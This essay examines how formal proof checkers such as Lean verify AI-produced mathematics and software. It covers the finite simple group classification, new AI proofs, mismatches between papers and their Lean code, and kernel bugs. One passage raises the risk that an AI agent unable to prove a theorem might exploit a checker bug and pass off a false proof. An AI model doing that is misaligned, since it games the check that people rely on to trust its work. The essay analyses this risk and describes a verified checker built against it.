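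A verified proof can still be hard to use. Anthropic published this one without comments, and about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file. An update to Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files. Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can follow.

### The longest human proof

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry groups, such as the rotations of a cube. The theorem that classifies them puts each in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, roughly 15,000 pages in all. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a formal version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture,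 on the densest way to pack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years.

The formalization exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a key step in the classification. Human reviewers had accepted the theorem's 1986 proof, but *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

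Checking the statement is much harder here than for Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, so the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions in another library. Those definitions still amount to less than one line for every 7,000 in the proof. But when Xena Project discussed the result in November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

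Buzzard considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out a faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would then claim less than mathematicians intended and could still have a valid proof.

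Better libraries could reduce how much people have to read. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines beyond those in Mathlib. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a reusable library of 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. People would have to check such a library's definitions only once, however many theorems used them.

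### Results that nobody had proved before

Mathematicians already trusted the human proofs of both these theorems. When an AI proves something new, the formal check may be the main evidence that the result is true. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean.

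*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports another new result, an AI's proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. An earlier attempted proof, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong. The conjecture concerns polynomials that turn n bits into a number between 0 and 1. If the output varies substantially and no term multiplies more than d bits together, then some single bit must have a noticeable influence on the output, and the minimum influence depends on d but not on n. It follows that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question can't, on most inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson notes that most researchers had not expected such speedups to exist, so the conclusion alone would not have alerted a reader to a mistake in the new proof.

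Computers checked some proofs before anyone understood them. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, texted that the proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Aaronson (2026) quotes this in *The Mathocalypse* and notes that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. A referee would have found this proof very hard to check by reading it, but its Lean certificate gave mathematicians good reason to believe the result before they could follow the argument.

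A computer-checked proof may cover less than the paper it accompanies. Xena Project counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the attached code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* found the same kind of mismatch in an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

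### When the checker is wrong

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers that has been open for nearly a century. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the "disproof" relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report.

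Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean puts too much into its kernel, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura still recommends independent checkers, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each, but advises users to keep them up to date.

More capable models add to this risk because they are better at finding such bugs, and an AI agent that couldn't prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an agent do this without being asked, but considered the run of newly found bugs serious enough to build a checker called con-leche. It comes with a proof of its own reliability, and mathematicians used it when they rushed to check the Riemann proof.

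### Software with proofs

Con-leche is also an example of AI-written software that people can trust without reading all of it. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche's algorithm will never accept a contradiction, as long as the version of set theory used in the proof is consistent. The program is also fast enough to be practical, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

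However, the proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. The compiled version of Trail of Bits' string function, for example, behaved differently from its logical definition. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way, so a user can run both and compare the results.

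AI is reducing the human effort this kind of work takes. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early report on the coding agent Claude Code, found that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager". The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026) describes a later model that wrote both a program for finding where two polygons overlap and the program's proof. In 2021, people verifying a related polygon algorithm for NASA wrote 700 lemmas by hand.

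Both con-leche and the polygon program have short, exact specifications (descriptions of what the program must do), but much ordinary software does not. For the bank function in the first section, a full specification would list the same three conditions as the code, so reading it would take about as long as reading the function. If the programmer left the condition about frozen accounts out of both the specification and the code, the proof would still pass. Verification saves reviewers the most work when the specification is much shorter than the program or proof, as with a polygon algorithm or a theorem with a million-line proof.

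A specification also has to cover the right situations. A proof that one withdrawal works wouldn't rule out the earlier bug in which two simultaneous withdrawals both go through. Reviewers of AI-written changes also worry about unwritten project rules, which a proof can't cover until someone writes them down.

### Work without a formal check

Most research papers come without a formal proof, and many make claims that no proof could settle. According to Xena Project, OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, and only about 45% came with any Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on such an error. Buzzard told Anthropic that without formal proofs, rigorously checking AI-generated mathematics is usually extremely costly and has to be led by people. Even with a formal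 proof, a person has to decide whether a paper's theorems are worth publishing.

Formal checking also gives AI systems feedback that other work lacks. In the Fermat project, the agents could check a proof in Lean soon after writing it, whereas an agent designing a payment system may not learn for months that it misunderstood what the bank needed. If models therefore improve faster at tasks with automatic checks, those checks will be most useful where models are already strongest. People will then spend more of their reviewing time on work where models are less reliable and errors are harder to prove.
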